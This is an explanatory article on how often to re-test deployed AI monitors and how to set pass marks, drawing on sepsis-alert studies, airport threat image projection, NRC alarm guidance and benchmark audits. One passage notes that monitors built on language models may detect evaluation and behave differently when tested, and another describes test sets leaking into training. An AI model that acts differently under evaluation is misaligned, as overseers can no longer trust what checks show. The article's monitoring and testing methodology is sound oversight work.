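# Periodic checks of deployed AI monitors: how often to re-test and what counts as a pass

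## Why a working AI monitor has to be tested again

An AI monitor is an AI system that watches a stream of events and flags the dangerous ones, usually for a person to review. Some hospitals run one that scores every inpatient several times an hour for signs of sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. On a production line, a camera and an image classifier can pick out castings with hairline cracks. A security firm may use one to watch night video from a rail yard and raise an alarm when somebody climbs the fence. A more recent kind reads an AI chat assistant's replies and flags those that could hurt someone.

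Developers normally test a monitor before launch, but the result holds only for the software and data in use at the time. Later, a camera lens may get dirty, a hospital may change how it records drug doses, the supplier of a chat assistant may release a new version that words its mistakes differently, or a manager may raise the alert threshold because staff complained about too many alerts. Any of these changes can lower the share of dangerous cases the monitor catches without producing an error message.

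The detection rate, also called sensitivity in medicine and recall in machine learning, is the share of dangerous cases that the monitor flags. A miss is a dangerous case that the monitor does not flag, and a false alarm is a harmless case that it does. Most monitors compute a score for each case and flag it when the score reaches a threshold. An operator can lower the threshold to get fewer misses but more false alarms, or raise it for the opposite effect.

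A check is one planned test of a monitor in service. The operator sets the pass mark beforehand by stating the number of test cases and the most misses the monitor can have and still pass. The re-test interval is the time, or the number of cases handled, between two scheduled checks. Because a check uses a limited number of cases, a bad monitor can pass by luck. A 95% confidence level means that a monitor whose true detection rate is below the acceptable level has at most a 5% chance of passing.

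### The silent failure

An AI monitor can break without anyone noticing, because it normally raises few flags and a broken monitor looks the same as a quiet day. Staff can judge whether each flag was right, but they don't see what the monitor missed. They find out about a miss only if they discover the harm, and sometimes not even then, because a patient can get worse or a part can crack for many reasons.

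A silent failure occurs when a monitor's detection rate falls below the acceptable level and the drop stays hidden until a check or a real dangerous case reveals it. The silent failure rate is the expected number of these failures per monitor per unit of time.

Counting flags helps a little. If a monitor normally raises a hundred flags a day and today raises none, somebody will probably ask why. But where dangerous events are rare, as at the rail yard fence, a month without a flag is normal, so the count is almost no evidence of whether the monitor works. Partial failures are hard to spot even when flags are frequent.

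### Twenty invented hospitals

In this hypothetical example, 20 hospitals offer their patients a chat assistant, and each uses a copy of the same classifier to screen the assistant's messages for unsafe medication advice. At launch the classifier detects 98% of the unsafe messages, and the hospitals have agreed to accept no less than 90%.

| | One hospital | All 20 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per month | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
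| Unsafe messages per month | about 40 | about 800 |
| Misses per month at launch (98% detected) | 0.8 | 16 |
| Misses per month at the lowest acceptable rate (90% detected) | 4 | 80 |
| Silent failures per year (assumed) | 0.5 | 10 |

The silent failure rate of 0.5 per hospital per year is an assumption, and results that depend on it are only as reliable as it is. At that rate, each hospital would average one failure every two years, and the 20 hospitals together would average one about every five weeks.

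If the detection rate in one hospital drops from 98% to 80%, correct flags fall from about 39 a month to 32, and misses rise from about one to eight. The change may be hard to notice because the number of unsafe messages also varies by chance. If that number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare, independent events, a classifier that still detects 98% will produce 32 or fewer correct flags in about one month out of seven. False alarms land in the same queue, which makes the change even harder to notice.

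### A sepsis alarm that hundreds of hospitals used

The best-documented real case is the Epic Sepsis Model, a monitor that raised frequent alerts. Epic Systems, which makes software for electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with patient outcomes at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They reviewed 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, took the scores the model had computed every 15 minutes, and determined from the records which patients had developed sepsis.

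Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations, and at an alert threshold of 6 the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It still produced alerts for 6,971 hospitalizations, 18% of the total, so anyone who judged it by how often it alerted would have thought it was working.

Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported that 60% of the patients the model missed still received antibiotics in time, because their doctors had recognized the illness without it. Epic disputed the study, and part of the disagreement was over which cases to count as sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the Michigan team conceded that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone. A hospital committee had chosen the model's threshold from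 within the range of five to eight that Epic suggested, according to Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*.

Kamran and colleagues also analyzed 77,582 hospitalizations at the same medical center from 2018 to 2020. When they counted every score up to the patient's discharge, the model detected 79% of sepsis cases. When they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, it detected 38%. When they counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis (an order for a blood culture, a lactate test, fluids or antibiotics), it detected 20%. The model could use doctors' orders as input, so some of its apparent skill probably came from patients whom the doctors had already spotted. This matters for anyone designing a check, because with the same tool, hospital and threshold,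 the detection rate ranged from 20% to 79% depending on how late a flag could arrive and still count.

Results also varied elsewhere. Harris Health, a public system in Houston, switched on the first version of the Epic sepsis model in December 2022, a year and a half after the Michigan study appeared. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 encounters from 2023 that began in the system's two emergency departments. The alert caught 41.5% of sepsis cases over the whole hospital encounter, and 14.7% within the six-hour window that Epic recommended. In half of the sepsis cases with an alert, the alert came after the sepsis had begun. A separate study of nine hospitals, summarized in University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found worse performance where sepsis,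 cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

All of this concerns the first version of the model. Epic released a second in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems and found it better than the old one at every site. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.63 for the old version in the 2021 study.

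The sites still differed, even though each had tuned the model to its own patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have had to set the threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. Using the same threshold at both would have produced very different detection rates, so a pass at one hospital is weak evidence about another. Epic told Wong and colleagues that in August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version and more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first.

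The sepsis case only partly supports repeated testing. It shows that a monitor can run in hundreds of hospitals with a detection rate its users would be unlikely to accept if they knew it, and that finding this out took a deliberate comparison with the true outcomes. But it isn't evidence that the monitor got worse over time, because the first version may never have worked well at Michigan. If so, a single sound check at the start would have exposed the problem.

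In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the only study here that looked for decay, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts without showing clinicians the scores. They calculated the AUC each week for 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024 and detected no drift. This is evidence that monitors do not always decay within months. But the study covers less than half a year in which nobody changed the model, and the AUC depends only on how the scores rank patients. If all scores had fallen by the same amount, the AUC would not have changed, but the detection rate at a fixed threshold would have dropped.

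### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field beyond sepsis. The survey, by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops in April and May 2025 with 33 experts from federal agencies, 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and 157 members of a NIST consortium.

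"Monitoring" has a broader sense there: it covers any measurement of an AI system after deployment, whatever that system does. Rao and colleagues sorted the statements and the papers into six categories:

- functionality, or whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational monitoring, which concerns steady service from the infrastructure
- human factors, meaning the quality and transparency of the system for the people who deal with it
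- security against attacks and misuse
- compliance with laws, standards and guidelines
- large-scale impacts on human flourishing

A periodic check of an AI monitor belongs mainly under functionality, where the practitioners reported lacking several things such a check needs. They wanted baselines and "deviation thresholds" at which somebody has to act. They also lacked good sets of cases with known right answers, and in live operation the true answer often arrives late, is expensive to obtain or never comes. One participant complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against." Another asked, "How often should we be re-evaluating?" Rao and colleagues list that question among those still open, and they stress that participants repeatedly asked for guidance on methods.

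The survey reports opinions. The organizers took notes at the workshops instead of recording them, limited two of the three to invited participants, and did not try to count how often deployed systems fail. The survey is therefore poor evidence of the size of the problem, but it is fairly good evidence that no accepted re-test interval or pass mark existed in mid-2025, because people who would have known of one were asking for it. It also suggests that methods may already exist in research outside AI, under other names. Industries that have tested alarms and emergency shutdown equipment for decades are an obvious place to look.

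### How often to test, and what counts as a pass

Anyone who runs an AI monitor has to decide how often to re-test it and what counts as a pass. Each decision affects the other, so it doesn't work to hand them to different people, such as the schedule to an operations manager and the pass mark to a statistician.

Suppose the invented hospitals run a monthly check with ten unsafe test messages and allow no misses. A faulty classifier that detects just under 90% of unsafe messages will still catch all ten about 35% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). Each false pass leaves it in service for at least another month, so the monthly check gives less protection against a failure of this size than its schedule suggests. Using more test cases in each check would help, but they take expert time, and a hospital with a limited number of cases a year would have to run fewer checks.

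Frequent testing produces more false failures, in which a working classifier fails a check by chance. Monthly checks in 20 hospitals make 240 checks a year. If working classifiers fail 5% of them, staff will investigate about 12 false failures a year, compared with the 10 real silent failures that the example assumes. Quarterly checks with the same pass mark would reduce the false failures to about four. But a classifier that slips to 80% in the week after a quarterly check would run for nearly three months before the next one and let through more than 20 unsafe messages.

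## Choosing what each check puts to the monitor

A check needs cases with known right answers, and an operator can get them in two ways. One is to take a live-traffic sample, which is a set of real cases that people, or another trusted method, judge afterwards. The other is to put seeded cases, which are test inputs with known right answers, through the live monitor.

A live-traffic sample tests the monitor on the cases it really has to handle, but dangerous cases are rare in most streams, and missed ones are rarer still.

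### Why a random sample finds so few misses

In one of the invented hospitals, a classifier at the lowest acceptable detection rate of 90% flags 36 of the month's 40 unsafe messages and misses four. If reviewers read a random 1,000 of the month's 50,000 messages, they find 0.08 misses on average, and in 92% of months they find none. If the classifier detected 98% of unsafe messages, they would find none in about 98% of months. A sample with no misses is therefore very weak evidence about which of the two classifiers the hospital has.

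Reading more messages raises the chance of finding a miss only slowly. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four misses, reviewers must read a share f of the traffic such that 1 − (1 − f)⁴ = 0.95. That gives f = 0.53, or about 26,000 messages, which at a minute each takes roughly 440 hours a month for a single hospital. Even then, one miss would be weak evidence that the classifier has got worse, because a classifier working at its launch rate also lets through about one unsafe message a month. Reviewers could skip the flagged messages, which staff review anyway, but this would save hardly any work because nearly all messages are unflagged.

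### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Many misses probably score just under the alert threshold. Reviewers can read more messages from that range and fewer from the rest, and then correct for the uneven selection. The correction uses p, the chance that the sampling plan gave a message of being selected. If a missed message had a 1 in 4 chance, it counts as four misses, because on average three others like it went unread. For k misses found among the unflagged messages, the estimated total M is

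M = 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₖ

and if staff have confirmed F of the flagged messages as unsafe,

estimated detection rate = F / (F + M)

Suppose 2,000 of the hospital's unflagged messages score just under the threshold, about 48,000 score well below it, and three of the four misses are in the smaller group. The reviewers read 800 messages from the smaller group (p = 0.4) and 200 from the larger one (p = 1/240). They now find 1.2 misses a month on average, 15 times as many as before, for the same amount of reading.

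A single month's estimate can still be far off. If the reviewers find one miss near the threshold, it counts as 2.5 misses, and the estimated detection rate is 36/38.5, or 94%. If they instead find one among the 200 low-scoring messages, it counts as 240, and the estimate drops to 13%. The errors in M average out over many months.

A bigger weakness is that some silent failures push the scores of dangerous messages far below the threshold. If a new release of the chat assistant words its mistakes in a way the classifier never learned, the missed messages may all score near zero, where the reviewers read only one message in 240. The reviewers should still sample that group, because weighting can't correct for messages that had no chance of being selected.

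### Putting known cases through the live monitor

With seeded cases, the operator can use as many dangerous cases as experts can write or collect. If the hospital seeds 30 unsafe messages, a classifier that catches 90% of unsafe messages will miss three of them on average. Staff would have to read 37,500 messages to find three misses by random review.

A seeded message should take the same route as a real one, from the assistant's output through scoring and the threshold to the review queue. Testing a separate copy of the classifier would not reveal a broken data feed or a changed threshold on the live system. The hospital also has to stop the message from reaching a patient and record which flags were tests so they don't distort its statistics.

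The weakness of seeded cases is that they may be unrealistic. A monitor's detection rate on them matches its rate on real cases only if the two are about equally hard to detect. Airports have dealt with this problem the longest.

### Threat image projection at airports

Threat image projection (TIP) is the most developed use of seeded cases, although it tests the people who read baggage X-rays, not a machine. The system projects a pre-recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife onto the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was projected. If it was not, staff inspect the bag. The system records every hit and miss, and EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a set level.

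In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1,199,838 projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years to find out how many images it takes to tell good screeners from weak ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation between screeners' scores that comes from real differences rather than chance. A common minimum is 0.7, but reliability should be at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person.

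About 100 images per screener were enough for 0.7 while the average hit rate stayed below 90%. As hit rates rose, the screeners' scores moved closer together, so the same number of images separated them less well. By the last half-year it took 189 images to reach 0.7 and 728 to reach 0.9, and no screener had seen that many. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become better at the job or more familiar with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, but each of its two libraries held only about 1,000, showing some 250 objects from four angles.

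They also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in a screener's TIP hit rate, so the hit rate does partly reflect the ability to detect real items. But screeners found only 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower rate than on projected images. Buser and colleagues warn against reading a TIP score of 90% as a 90% chance of catching a real threat. The gap may partly reflect which covert tests the airport chose, since screeners did much worse on those its quality team had graded as complex.

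Another possible cause is that projected threats can look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 screeners examined 600 such images with and without the threat. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it or seemed to pass through them. Buser and colleagues put the share at a third, citing the same earlier survey. Only the odd angle made threats easier to find, and only slightly. Without this effect, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Such flaws occurred in about 45% of images of loose items in a tray but only 7% of images of bags, so an airport can avoid most of them by choosing where to project threats.

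Riz à Porta and colleagues also had to correct for uneven sampling. Screeners at the airport had missed 12% of projected threats, but the researchers took a quarter of the study's images from those misses to include enough difficult ones. To describe what was typical at the airport, they in effect counted each missed image as 12/25 of an image (about 0.5) and each detected one as 88/75 (about 1.2).

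*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) suggests a simpler way to get realistic cases. Hofer and Schwaninger recommended pooling the data and using a large library representative of the items screeners must find. According to Buser and colleagues, reliability in that study was above 0.7 for checked baggage and at most 0.58 for cabin baggage. One likely reason is that the checked-baggage system showed complete pre-recorded bags, which staff could inspect beforehand to remove bad images. For the hospitals, this would mean seeding whole conversations that a pharmacist has read, rather than pasting a dangerous sentence into a random real reply.

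The hospitals could also copy covert tests by having someone pose as a patient and try to get unsafe advice from the assistant. This would test every step from the assistant's reply to the nurse's response to the flag. But these tests are slow, and the tester may not get any unsafe advice, so they can supplement seeded cases but not replace them.

### Quick operability checks and larger performance checks

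An operability check is a quick test that the monitor responds at all, while a performance check is a larger test that estimates how well it detects. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission separates the two in *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023), a draft guide to the alarms around nuclear sites that doesn't have the force of regulation. Its operability check is a walk test, in which a guard tells the alarm station that a test is coming and then crosses the detection zone. Guards do this in every segment of the perimeter at least every seven days, in an order that changes from week to week, and every segment has to raise an alarm.

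Staff run the performance test at least every six months, after repairs, and after any period out of service. For each segment, they identify the most vulnerable area and the way of moving most likely to get through it, such as crawling, rolling, jumping or climbing. They make 30 attempts there, and the system should detect all of them. If they can't try each approach equally often, they use the hardest one more. NRC staff suggest bad weather as a good time for a realistic test. They also want the segments tested in random order, because if the equipment happened to be more sensitive in the morning, a segment always tested then would look better protected than one always tested in the afternoon.

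These rules carry over to the hospital classifier fairly directly.

| Rule for the perimeter alarm | Version for the hospital classifier |
|---|---|
| Walk test of every segment at least every 7 days | At least weekly, send a blatantly unsafe message through every hospital's live system, in each language and from each type of device, and expect a flag every time |
| Performance test at least every six months | Seed a larger set of unsafe messages of varying difficulty and count the misses |
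| Test the weakest spot | Include the kinds of message on which the classifier has done worst, such as children's doses or drug interactions |
| Use the hardest approach | Include errors that are hard to see, such as a misplaced decimal point or one wrong sentence in a long, sensible reply |
| Test in random order | Spread the messages over random hours and days, and mix the types |

An operability check reveals a crashed service or a cut data feed. It will not reveal that the classifier's detection rate has dropped from 98% to 80%, because a classifier that weak will still flag a message telling a patient to take forty tablets at once. The check therefore has low coverage, meaning that it can reveal only a small share of possible silent failures, and testing more often cannot make up for that. A hospital that runs only this weekly check could record a year of passes while its classifier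 misses one unsafe message in five.

The NRC draft also offers the option of replacing each week's easy walk test with one difficult attempt. The results accumulate over the year and can replace the six-monthly test. This suits software well because, once an expert has written a difficult test message, sending it takes no more effort than sending an easy one.

The NRC's distinction between the two kinds of test is more worth following than its intervals. In the *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review*, NRC staff called the 1997 edition technically out of date, including on testing, and the draft that would replace it has essentially the same testing rules. Nothing ties the intervals of seven days and six months to how fast a classifier gets worse. A guard also has to walk the fence to do an operability check, whereas a hospital can automate the check and run it every hour.

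How much weight hard cases should get depends on whether someone is trying to evade the monitor. An intruder picks the weakest part of a fence, so at the rail yard the score on the hardest cases is the better one to judge by. The assistant's mistakes aren't aimed at the classifier's weaknesses, and the hospitals' 90% limit refers to the mix of unsafe messages that really occurs. Suppose 20% of those messages are hard to detect, and the classifier catches 75% of the hard ones and 97% of the others. Its overall detection rate is 92.6%, which is acceptable, but it would score 86% on a test set made up half of hard messages and 75% on a set of only hard ones. The hospital should weight each group by its share of real unsafe messages before comparing the result with the limit, and look at the score for hard messages separately.

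### Wrong labels

Even a few wrong labels in a test set can make a good monitor fail. If one of 30 messages labeled unsafe is actually safe, a perfect classifier won't flag it, and the check will count that as a miss. If the pass mark allows no misses, the classifier will fail every check that uses this test set.

Accurate labels matter even more in live-traffic samples. If reviewers wrongly judge 0.5% of safe messages to be unsafe, they will report about five false misses in a random sample of 1,000, along with an average of 0.08 real ones. When these results are scaled up to the month's traffic, a classifier that detects 90% of unsafe messages appears to detect about 12%. A second expert should therefore confirm each apparent miss before anyone counts it.

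A recent audit of a coding benchmark shows how many faulty items can survive a careful review. Developers used the benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, to compare AI models on 500 programming problems from open-source projects. It doesn't test monitors, but its problems play the same role as seeded cases because each comes with an automatic test of whether the answer is right. OpenAI had three experts review every candidate problem before it published the set in August 2024.

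OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a review of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name missing from the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't asked for.

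OpenAI chose these problems because models struggled with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. Even if every other problem were sound, about 82 of the 500 (16%) would be faulty. Faults should be more common among the items a good system fails, because a faulty test rejects correct answers. When a good classifier misses a seeded message, the label may be wrong, so a hospital should have someone check it again.

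However, rechecking only the missed cases would bias the result, because staff would remove the wrong labels that count against the classifier and keep those that count in its favor. They should either settle the labels before the check, using at least two experts who work independently, or recheck the flagged cases as strictly as the missed ones.

### Cases that are too easy

Patient complaints, incident reports and misses from live-traffic samples are better sources of seeded cases than old flags. So are messages written by pharmacists who haven't seen what the classifier tends to flag. Old flags are convenient because staff have already confirmed which were right, but the classifier caught all of those messages, so a set made from them would give a detection rate of 100% at launch whatever the true rate was.

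Seeded cases can also be recognizable as tests. If all test messages come from one template or carry the same dummy patient number, a later version of the classifier may learn to react to the template or number. Monitors built on large language models carry a further risk, because some models can detect when they are being evaluated and may then behave differently than in normal use, as Rao and colleagues point out. A blind comparison would help. If a pharmacist can't tell seeded messages from real ones, obvious differences are at least unlikely.

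Buser and colleagues recommend that airports replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. If a hospital with a fixed limit did the same, the harder cases would lower the measured detection rate even if the classifier hadn't changed. The hospital could run both the old and new sets once on the same version of the classifier to see how much of any drop comes from the new cases.

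### Cases that leak into training or tuning

The other fault OpenAI found was leakage. The benchmark's problems and solutions were public, so developers could easily train models on them by accident. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the problems over as many as 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, also rates it "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

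A hospital's private test messages are much less exposed than a public benchmark, but they can still leak during routine maintenance. The supplier may collect logs from all 20 hospitals, including the seeded messages, and retrain the classifier on them. After a failed check, engineers may add the missed messages to the training data or lower the threshold until the classifier flags them. If the hospital then repeats the check with the same messages, a pass shows only that the classifier now flags those messages.

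Several precautions take little effort. Staff can tag seeded messages in the logs so that the supplier can exclude them from training, and keep some messages hidden from everyone who trains or tunes the classifier. OpenAI recommends password-protecting test sets and strictly using canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that let developers recognize and filter out test material. Staff can also compare the classifier's results on old cases and new ones of similar difficulty. If it does much better on the old ones, it has probably been exposed to them.

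Reusing test messages is harmless as long as nobody changes the classifier, because a fixed classifier doesn't learn from the messages it scores. But it normally gives the same message the same score every time, so repeating a set adds no new information about the detection rate. To estimate how many real unsafe messages the classifier catches, each performance check needs new messages. A repeated set is still useful for detecting changes in the system, since one must have occurred if an old message's score moves.

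## Setting the pass mark for a single check

With a strict pass mark, few bad classifiers pass, but many good ones fail. A hospital can reduce both errors at once only by using more test messages.

### The zero-miss rule

The simplest pass mark allows no misses. Suppose the classifier detects a share R of unsafe messages, and its result on one test message has no bearing on its result on the next. It then catches all n test messages with probability Rⁿ. For a confidence level C, a classifier at the limit R should pass with a probability of at most 1 − C. Solving Rⁿ = 1 − C for n gives

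n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

rounded up to a whole number. With R = 0.90 and C = 0.95, n is 2.996/0.105, or 28.4, so the hospital needs 29 messages.

| Lowest acceptable detection rate | Test cases needed at 95% confidence, with no misses | Time in which one hospital sees that many real unsafe messages |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 3 weeks |
| 95% | 59 | 6 weeks |
| 99% | 299 | 7 months |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 6 years |

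At 95% confidence, the rule of three approximates the number of test cases needed as 3 divided by the acceptable miss rate. Cutting that rate by a factor of ten therefore takes about ten times as many cases.

People often read more into a clean result than it can support. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this arithmetic to eight public sets of prompts that developers use to test whether an AI model produces harmful output. A model that produces harmful output for one prompt in 1,000 has a 73.1% chance of a clean result on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts. Even the largest set, with 2,100 prompts, is too small to bring that chance below 5%. Seven of the eight sets are large enough to do so for a model that produces harmful output for one prompt in 100.

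### How often a good monitor fails

The zero-miss formula doesn't account for how often a good monitor would fail the check. A classifier that still detects 98% of unsafe messages, as it did at launch, has a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of catching all 30 test messages, so it would fail nearly half its checks.

With this many false failures, engineers will probably stop investigating failures carefully. Suppose the hospitals test every quarter and repair every faulty classifier they find. At 0.5 silent failures a year, about 12% of the classifiers will have developed a fault by the next check. Nearly all of those will fail a check that requires 30 out of 30, but so will 45% of the classifiers that still work. Only about one failed check in five would come from a faulty classifier.

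The remedy is to allow a few misses and use more messages. If a classifier detects a share d of unsafe messages, the probability that it misses no more than c out of n is

P(pass) = dⁿ + n(1 − d)dⁿ⁻¹ + … + (n choose c)(1 − d)ᶜdⁿ⁻ᶜ

where "n choose c" is the number of ways to pick c messages out of n. For each c, the hospital looks for the smallest n at which a classifier that detects 90% passes no more than 5% of the time.

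| Test messages | Misses allowed | False pass, if the classifier detects 90% | False failure, if it detects 98% | False failures a year in 20 hospitals tested quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 44% | 35 |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 23% | 19 |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 12% | 10 |
| 76 | 3 | 4.7% | 6.6% | 5 |
| 89 | 4 | 5.0% | 3.3% | 3 |

The last column assumes that all 20 classifiers still work. *SafeRestore* (2026), a study of AI that restores industrial images, lists the same sample sizes for zero to three errors. For a 95% limit, they are 59, 93, 124 and 153.

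All five pass marks give almost the same protection against a classifier at the limit, but some fail a good classifier more than ten times as often as others. With 89 messages and four misses allowed, about four in five failed checks would come from a faulty classifier, compared with about one in five under the 30-out-of-30 rule.

The 60 extra messages per check may not add much work, because all 20 hospitals can use the same ones. If a pharmacist needs ten minutes to write each message, four checks a year take 40 more hours of writing in total, and the hospitals avoid about 32 pointless investigations.

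### Choosing the number of cases and the allowed misses together

A pass-probability curve shows how often a monitor passes at each true detection rate. Statisticians who inspect batches of goods call it an operating characteristic curve. These are points on the curves for three of the possible pass marks:

| True detection rate | 30 messages, no misses | 61 messages, up to 2 misses | 89 messages, up to 4 misses |
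|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 85% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 4.2% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 95% | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| 98% | 55% | 88% | 97% |
| 99% | 74% | 98% | over 99% |

An ideal check would have a curve that jumped from 0% to 100% at the limit. More test messages make the curve steeper, which brings it closer to that ideal. To choose a pass mark, the hospital needs two points on the curve:

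1. Set the lowest acceptable detection rate and the largest tolerable chance of a false pass, here 90% and 5%.
2. Set the detection rate of a monitor that works as it should and the largest tolerable chance of a false failure, here 98% and 5%.
3. Starting with no allowed misses, find the smallest number of messages that keeps false passes within the limit.
4. Calculate the chance of a false failure. If it is too high, allow one more miss and go back to step 3.

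In the hospital example, this procedure stops at 89 messages and four misses. If the hospitals could tolerate 15% false failures, it would stop at 61 messages and two misses.

The number of messages needed depends heavily on the gap between the two detection rates. If the classifier had detected only 95% at launch, the hospital would need roughly 300 messages to keep both errors at 5%. *Available Guardrails* (2026), which studies pass rules for machine-learning systems that may decline to answer, makes the general point that any system better than the limit can pass in principle, but the sample needed for a high chance of passing can grow rapidly as the gap shrinks. A developer who wants later checks to need fewer messages therefore has a reason to launch a monitor with a detection rate well above the limit.

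The curve also shows that a classifier that has slipped from 98% to 95%, which is still acceptable, fails the 89-message check almost half the time. People could reasonably disagree about whether this is a false failure, since the classifier's miss rate has more than doubled and the hospital may well want to know.

### The exact interval behind the pass mark

After the check, the same arithmetic can be used to calculate a range of plausible detection rates from the result. The Clopper-Pearson interval gives this range using the binomial distribution without approximation, which is why statisticians call it exact. Its one-sided 95% lower bound is the detection rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur 5% of the time. With no misses in n cases, the bound is 0.05^(1/n).

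A classifier that catches 30 out of 30 has a lower bound of 90.5%. One that catches 57 out of 60 has an observed rate of 95% but a lower bound of 87.6%, so the result doesn't show that it meets the 90% limit. *Available Guardrails* explains that requiring the lower bound to reach the limit is equivalent to setting a maximum number of misses in advance.

The interval is useful when a check doesn't go to plan. Suppose a hospital seeds 61 messages and plans to allow two misses, but a second pharmacist, who doesn't know the results, finds that three of the messages are safe. A classifier whose miss rate is exactly at the limit would miss two or fewer of the remaining 58 messages 6.2% of the time, so the check no longer meets the 5% standard. The hospital should either allow only one miss or replace the three messages.

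Many AI evaluations use a simpler error bar based on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested it in *Position* on simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, error bars meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. A perfect score gives an error bar of zero width, so 30 detections out of 30 would imply a detection rate of exactly 100%.

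Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson score interval, an approximation that behaves much better in small samples. They find the Clopper-Pearson interval too wide. This is reasonable advice for estimating a score, but a pass mark has to cap how often a monitor exactly at the required detection rate passes by chance. The Wilson interval doesn't guarantee that cap. Its one-sided bound would let a hospital accept 25 detections out of 25 as proof of a 90% detection rate, a result that a monitor with a 90% rate achieves 7.2% of the time. A Bayesian interval that treats all detection rates as equally likely beforehand requires 28 out of 28, almost the same as the 29 out of 29 required by the exact Clopper-Pearson method.

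Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against using the bootstrap for small evaluations. The bootstrap is a popular shortcut that estimates uncertainty by resampling the test results. The software that accompanies the paper does not report statistics on fewer than 15 cases.

Arawjo is mainly concerned with evaluations in which a large language model judges the answers. Statistical tests on these judgments produced too many false findings, even when the model agreed closely with human raters. Seeded cases mostly avoid this problem because experts have settled the right answers in advance. But if a hospital uses a language model to decide which messages in a live-traffic sample are unsafe, the interval around the detection rate will not account for the judge's errors. Arawjo proposes having people label some of the cases, using those labels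 to estimate the judge's bias, and correcting the result.

### Pass marks in other fields

The NRC draft guide for perimeter alarms sets a target of 90% probability of detection with 95% confidence. It requires 30 detections in 30 attempts, which is one attempt more than the minimum under the zero-miss rule. The weekly option is looser and requires 50 detections in 52 weeks for a segment. A sensor that detects 90% of attempts would pass in about one year out of ten.

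NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2023) was issued for comment as the intended Revision 4 but has not become final. NRC's *Materials and Plant Protection (Division 5)*, updated on September 8, 2026, still lists Revision 3, from October 1997, as the newest final version. A broader rewrite of the security rules, NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), came out in June, but the 13 draft guides issued with it, listed in NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026), do not include the one on perimeter alarms. The delay does not affect pass marks, because the 1997 edition has the same table of attempts and detections.

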